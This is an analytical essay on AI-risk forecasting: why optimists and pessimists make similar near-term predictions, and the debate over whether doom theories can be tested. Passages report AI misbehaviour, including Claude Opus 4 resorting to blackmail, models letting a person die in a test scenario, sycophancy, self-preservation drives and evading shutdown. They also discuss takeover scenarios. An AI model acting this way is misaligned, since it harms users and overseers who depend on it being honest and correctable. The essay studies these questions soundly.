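The other post, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), announced a research organization called STABL and restated the case for normal technology, with Rishi Bommasani as a new co-author. It charted views of AI by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics score high on the first and low on the second. Defenders of existing professions and rules score low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously.

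Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where enthusiasts think superintelligence will quickly cure nearly every disease and doubters reply that clinical trials take years. They accept the doubters' point, then ask how to make trials faster.

Kapoor and Narayanan still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, but they now give more attention to recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they explained why they did not discuss it much, but in 2026 measuring progress towards it was the first item on their research agenda. They had asked frontier AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write papers, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the results. They see a large and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks.

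METR's estimate and the reviewers who rejected the papers can both be right. A reader of the Asterisk article described a world in which AI does 60 to 70% of the tasks in AI research, such as debugging and running experiments, while people still supply the new ideas. Progress in that world could be much faster than before even though no AI could write a good paper alone. The teams disagree about how long such a stage would last. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation regularly with newer models. If reviewers are still rejecting the papers at the end of 2027, that will count against forecasts of superhuman researchers by then.

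The forecasts for 2027 are now far enough apart that the outcome will be evidence for one side. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kapoor and Narayanan have published no figure, but suppose they would say 1%. If such AI arrives by then, the result will favor Lifland and colleagues by between 35 and 65 to 1, or five to six bits of evidence. If it doesn't, the result will favor Kapoor and Narayanan by between 0.6 and 1.5 bits.

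That second result may be hard to claim, because Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and they are urging companies and governments to slow it, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If a pause happens, their forecast won't have failed. Kapoor and colleagues object to making slower progress the main protection against AI's dangers. They prefer a broad set of defenses, of which alignment is only one, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover.

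## Why near-term predictions so often agree

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" took more than a year to produce forecasts different enough to test. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent several days looking for bets and found almost none. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI made much the same short-run forecasts as the least worried. There are several possible explanations, but most fit only some of these cases.

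### Four reasons for weak cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues offer four reasons why their 2023 questions explained so little of the disagreement:

- The years before 2030 may be too small a part of the time up to 2100.
- The skeptics' estimates were so low that they could not coherently expect to raise them much.
- The participants may have missed better questions.
- People who expect AI to be dangerous may have pictured a more alarming event than others did when they read the same words.

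The study began in April 2023, so the end of 2030 is about a tenth of the way to 2100. If evidence about AI risk arrived at a steady rate, people would have a tenth of it by then, and closing 5% of the gap between the groups would be a good result for a single question. This applies much less to the concerned group, whose median member expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The end of 2030 is about a third of the way to that date.

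The limit on small estimates explains why skeptics didn't expect to be persuaded, and it also applies to people at the other extreme. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a 2% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 50%. The limit doesn't explain Christiano's case. His estimate of an AI takeover was 22%, so it could have moved a lot in either direction, but he didn't include it when he listed what an olympiad gold medal would change.

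Rosenberg and colleagues add that people who disagree a lot will probably not find one question that would settle their disagreement, because if it existed they would already disagree less. That is plausible for questions people can look into today, but less convincing for future events, because two people can agree completely about what an AI-driven boom would mean and still have to wait to see whether one happens.

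### Disagreement about what happens after a threshold

An AI has to be very capable before it can kill everyone. If optimists and pessimists differ only about what such an AI would do, they can make the same predictions about the years before it exists, and nothing that happens in those years will be evidence for either side. Yudkowsky gave this explanation in 2021, when he said that he and Christiano would both extend current trends in a straight line. The joint article by the two rival teams also supports it, since they agreed mostly about the period before strong AGI.

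In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that catastrophe is nearly certain. According to a review in Lawfare, the thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Only the third question is clearly about the period before such an AI exists.

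The participants in the 2023 study also argued mostly about later events. One skeptic thought an AI might be as happy doing pure mathematics as getting rid of people, and put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%. Another pointed out that people have never tried to kill every cockroach. A concerned participant answered that a system can imitate people across all its training data without thinking as they do, and then behave differently in a new situation. Others said that an AI with no ill will might still want the land, energy and materials that people use. These arguments imply little about an AI that is too weak to act on its goals.

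In Field's survey, AI experts rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows some of the average ratings.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
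| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The three professions nearly agreed that advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they disagreed widely about whether people could still turn it off. We should expect this if the dispute is about later events. However, they also disagreed about whether existing methods can produce AGI, and the next few years could provide evidence on that. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, so these averages are rough.

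Long-term interest rates don't distinguish the two sides either, and the timing of the disputed events doesn't fully explain why, since a 30-year bond matures well after many people expect AI to become dangerous. Investors who expect a boom and investors who expect extinction both want to save less, so both expectations push rates in the same direction.

Christiano's account doesn't fit this explanation neatly either, because he expects an economic boom before any catastrophe and Yudkowsky does not. In 2021 they struggled to find near-term predictions they disagreed on because the part of the run-up where their views differ had not started.

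### Loose wording

One of the 2023 questions was whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own costly AIs after it showed "power-seeking behavior". Seizing control of weapons would count, but so would opening a bank account without permission or trying to manipulate someone into acting on the AI's behalf. People who gave very different probabilities, or drew different conclusions from the event, may have had different events in mind.

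Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe would be 30% if an AI seized weapons and 1% if it opened a bank account, and that either event would count as a "yes" to a forecasting question. One thinks a "yes" would involve weapons four times out of five, and the other thinks one time out of ten. Their risk estimates given a "yes" would then be about 24% and 4%. They would agree once they saw what the AI had done, even though these estimates suggest that they disagree about what the evidence means. If many participants were in this position, real events will bring their views closer together than their forecasts implied.

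In the joint article, loose wording probably hid some disagreement about how soon AI will do everyday chores reliably. More often, loose wording has made predictions hard to score, such as those about romantic chatbots or about whether Bostrom will think AGI exists.

Precise wording hasn't solved the problem, though. The terms of Christiano and Yudkowsky's olympiad bet were clear enough for them to settle it within days, but the result provided only one bit of evidence, about mathematics. Loose wording also doesn't explain away the biggest relevant difference in the 2023 study. The researchers asked twice, in slightly different words, whether evaluators would find that AI has dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown. The median concerned participant said 40% after about ten minutes' thought and 25% after about an hour. The median skeptic said 1% both times.

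### What is easy to measure

People who write forecasting questions need answers that nobody can dispute, so they tend to ask about test scores, revenue and economic growth. In February 2023 the technology executive Adam D'Angelo bet that AI would start to have large effects within four years, and his example was measured American growth of 3% instead of 2%, which anyone can check. But most participants in the 2023 study considered even faster growth irrelevant to AI risk.

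Several of the study's other uninformative questions could also be settled by counting. One asked whether five apps written entirely by AI would reach Apple's top ten and five AI-written review articles would appear in well-regarded journals. Another asked whether one American party's voters would be at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority in a poll. By contrast, many of the most informative questions relied on judgement, such as whether evaluators would conclude that a model was dangerous, or whether a panel chosen by the concerned side would accept a solution to alignment. Questions more closely tied to catastrophe tended to depend more on a judge whom one side might not trust.

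The pattern has exceptions. One of the concerned group's most informative questions was whether major powers would declare war on each other, which is easy to verify. The group expected to learn even more from a question about very fast world economic growth, which is also measurable.

Choosing better questions clearly helps, as the interviews with experts showed. But even the questions from those interviews and from the two-month search in 2023 would settle little of the dispute. Reliance on convenient measures is therefore unlikely to be the main reason near-term predictions agree, unless there are much better questions that no one has found.

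### Theory, base rates and trusted peers

Both groups in the 2023 study accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people will keep living safely alongside something smarter than themselves. Skeptics compared AI to earlier technology scares, such as the Y2K bug, and the concerned group compared it to the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, which was bad for many other species.

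Past frequencies cannot show which comparison is right. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, who used London's death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation, but there are no such records of civilizations that built superhuman AI.

The two groups also respond to different kinds of evidence. A finding of dangerous abilities would raise the skeptics' risk estimates proportionally far more than the concerned group's, because skeptics want to see such abilities demonstrated and the concerned group already largely assumes them. A theoretical solution to alignment would reassure only the concerned group.

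Someone who relies on base rates and someone who relies on theory will often both extend the current trend when asked about next year, and differ only over longer periods. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the economist Ezra Karger found that skeptics tend to expect gradual change and a resilient world, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts. But a person who expects abrupt change can still expect most years to be ordinary, and so can make the same forecast for next year as a skeptic.

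No one has shown that either method is accurate over the period in dispute. Philip Tetlock and colleagues have found that experts can beat simple extrapolation on some questions about world politics even 25 years ahead, though their forecasts are much less accurate at that range than at two years. The dispute about AI concerns an unprecedented event and a period about three times as long as those 25 years.

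Loyalty to one's own side might also keep estimates from changing, since each group expected to learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. The skeptics' next best question, about technologies capable of causing extinction, also depended on the opinions of superforecasters. One skeptic said that if alignment researchers weren't convincing now, a change in their views would be little reason to follow them. The concerned group was a little more willing to learn from superforecasters than the skeptics were to learn from alignment researchers.

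There are good reasons to doubt that people keep their estimates simply because they defer to their own side. The skeptics' final estimates differed by a factor of up to 20,000, so they were hardly copying each other. Superforecasters on the later monthly panel also raised their forecasts of AI's impact more than the experts did. And if people mainly followed their own side, the two sides' near-term forecasts should drift apart, yet they expect the same test scores despite distrusting each other's reasoning. Loyalty might still explain why their estimates of catastrophe stay fixed.

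The groups may also differ in temperament, though nobody tested this. The researchers noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

### Forecasts that differ but have no bearing on catastrophe

The agreement between the two sides is easy to exaggerate. Their medians differed by at least 10 percentage points on 23 of the 2023 study's 36 forecasting questions about 2030. But only six of those 23 questions had answers that would be expected to close at least 1% of the median pair's disagreement about risk, and two of the six were versions of the question about evaluators.

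The three widest gaps were all on questions that would not bring people together:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Expected change in disagreement about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | Practically none |
| Four peer-reviewed papers show AI pursuing convergent instrumental goals | 65% | 14% | None |
| The US implements at least 4 of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | Grows by 7% |

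So in this study, near-term disagreements were common. What was scarce was a near-term disagreement that also had something to do with catastrophe.

Forecasters can expect fast AI progress without expecting it to raise the risk of catastrophe. A skeptic with the alias Flint gave a 75% chance that by 2030 a robot would be able to assemble a complex model car from written instructions, while Yael, a concerned participant, gave 33%. Yet Flint would put the risk of catastrophe at 1.1% whether or not the robot succeeded.

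Flint also took part in one of the study's better tests, on whether evaluators would find the three dangerous abilities. Flint gave this a 1% chance, and a concerned participant called Riley gave it 55%. Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and would go to 35% if evaluators found the abilities and about 24% if they didn't. Under the study's method of combining their forecasts, the expected gap between their risk estimates falls from about 29 percentage points to 24. On the study's measure of disagreement, that is a reduction of 23%, more than four times the figure for the median pair. Finding the abilities would also favour Riley's forecast by 55 to 1, and not finding them would favour Flint's by 2.2 to 1.

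An individual optimist and pessimist can therefore have a much sharper test of their disagreement than their groups do. Comparing group medians hides such pairs, as does asking only well-known representatives of each side to bet.

### The charge that a theory of doom cannot be tested

Critics say that if a pessimist's theory predicts nothing unusual until just before everyone dies, it cannot be tested and nobody should hold it with confidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this case against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the debate. Barnett and Besiroglu have been held to a prediction themselves, having lost the 2022 bet against rapid progress.

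Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that AI trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of how training produces motives that also predicts something about current systems. They don't ask to see a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. In the chapter that presents the book's main argument, they found parables about aliens and an imaginary company, and almost no research on real models. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly. After each surprise, the two said their theory had been compatible with it all along.

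Other critics focus on the pessimists' confidence. A person who is more than 90% confident of an outcome is claiming to know a lot about what causes it, and that knowledge normally lets them predict earlier events too. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. People who forecast the climate of 2100 also have forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

By the rules of probability, events can justify more confidence in a pessimist's theory only if they were more likely on that theory than on its rivals. If those events had not happened, the pessimist should have become less confident. So if a pessimist has become more confident over the years, either the theory made predictions, which its supporters should state, or the confidence came from something other than events.

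People can learn something by reasoning, without observing anything new. A mathematician does this by proving a theorem, and a pessimist may have become more worried by finding flaws in one proposed alignment method after another. But an outsider who can't judge the pessimist's arguments has nothing to check.

### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. Physicists could calculate that a rocket was able to reach the Moon, long before anyone could predict when one would or what rockets would be able to do in five years. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a quintillion. A beginner who plays the best chess program will lose, though nobody can predict the moves.

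These examples show that a theory can correctly predict an outcome without predicting the events that lead to it, but not that the pessimists' theory is correct. People can ignore the details of atomic decay and chess games because they have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay and chess programs win. Nobody has watched a superintelligence. The chess example also assumes two players with opposite aims, one of whom must lose, and whether AI and humanity will be in that position is a large part of the dispute. The Moon example supports a weaker claim than the pessimists need. People knew from physics that the trip was possible, just as the existence of human intelligence suggests that greater intelligence is possible. Concluding that a greater intelligence will almost certainly kill us takes several more steps.

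Another reply is that a theory can only be tested against another theory, so if pessimists and optimists predict the same things until it is too late, the optimists' theory is just as untested. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats "unfalsifiable" as if it meant "false". However, a catastrophe would refute an optimist at once, while each year without one is only weak evidence against a pessimist who names no date. If the pessimist expects a 3% chance of catastrophe a year and the optimist expects almost none, it takes about 23 years without a catastrophe to double the odds that the optimist is right.

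### What the reply costs

A pessimist who relies on this reply can't also count ordinary AI news as evidence for their theory if that news is just as likely on rival theories. Christiano told Yudkowsky much the same in 2021.

Yudkowsky and Soares have not entirely kept to this. Barnett and colleagues quote an online appendix to the book that lists troubling behaviour by current AI. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, several models chose to let a person die in a scenario Anthropic had invented, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares write that such cases look "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Yet when language models are friendly, they call the models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies trained them to be friendly.

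If training makes a model act friendly whatever its motives are, friendliness is weak evidence about those motives, and a lapse that the training was supposed to prevent is stronger evidence. But pessimists can count such lapses in favour of their theory only if they would have counted the absence of lapses against it. Suppose their theory gave a 90% chance of lapses by 2025, and a rival theory gave 60%. The lapses favour the pessimists' theory by 1.5 to 1, but if there had been none, the result would have favoured the rival by 4 to 1.

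How strongly the incidents support Yudkowsky and Soares's theory also depends on which view it is compared with. They compare it with the view that making AI nice is easy, and the incidents do count against that view. The incidents count much less against the view that AI would often behave badly and developers would correct it.

For the same reason, people who predicted very powerful AI long ago deserve more credit than those who dismissed the idea, but not more than the many optimists who now expect it too.

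Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful about the story that takes up one of the book's three parts, in which a fictional AI called Sable causes human extinction. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. This fits the claim that only the endpoint is predictable. It also means that Yudkowsky and Soares shouldn't count it in the story's favour if early parts of it come true.

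### Optimists who expect gradual correction

Barnett and colleagues think people will make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by using each version, finding its faults and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares say this won't work, because engineers can test their ideas only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas must then work the first time on AI that can. Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be such a sharp line between the two. They compare a future AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily take over the world either. They think an AI like that could sometimes resist control, but people would have time to notice and correct problems.

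Their main evidence is that OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although nobody found a general solution to alignment. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect developers to be able to correct an AI that is still weak. Both theories predicted this record, or at least allow for it, so it is weak evidence for gradual correction over the book's theory.

*‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a fictional dialogue, criticizes this kind of reasoning. A spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme points out that earlier investors got back 144% of their money in two years, and calls it a purely empirical prediction that new investors will too. Another character answers that every forecast needs some theory connecting past observations to the future. This is correct and applies to anyone who extends a record of safe AI into a period when AI is much more powerful. But the example is loaded,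 because we already know why Ponzi schemes collapse, whereas optimists and pessimists disagree about whether control over AI will collapse for a similarly reliable reason.

Barnett and colleagues also explain away unwelcome evidence. They say the incidents in the appendix are rare, and typical of humans rather than aliens, since blackmail and antisemitism are things people do. This is a reasonable objection to the word "alien". But a theory of "human drives" can fit almost any behaviour, and it is not very reassuring, since people have often tried to seize power.

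The optimists' theory has the advantage of making predictions about the period before a catastrophe. If gradual correction works, developers should be able to eliminate a fault once they find it, and it should not keep returning in more capable models. Pessimists could agree that most such repairs will appear to succeed, so the two sides would have to give probabilities. Suppose optimists give a 95% chance that developers will eliminate a particular kind of deception within two generations of models, and pessimists give 80%. Success would favour the optimists by only about 1.2 to 1, while failure would favour the pessimists by 4 to 1. Kapoor and Narayanan have said what would count against their version of optimism, but Barnett and colleagues don't name a fault or a date.
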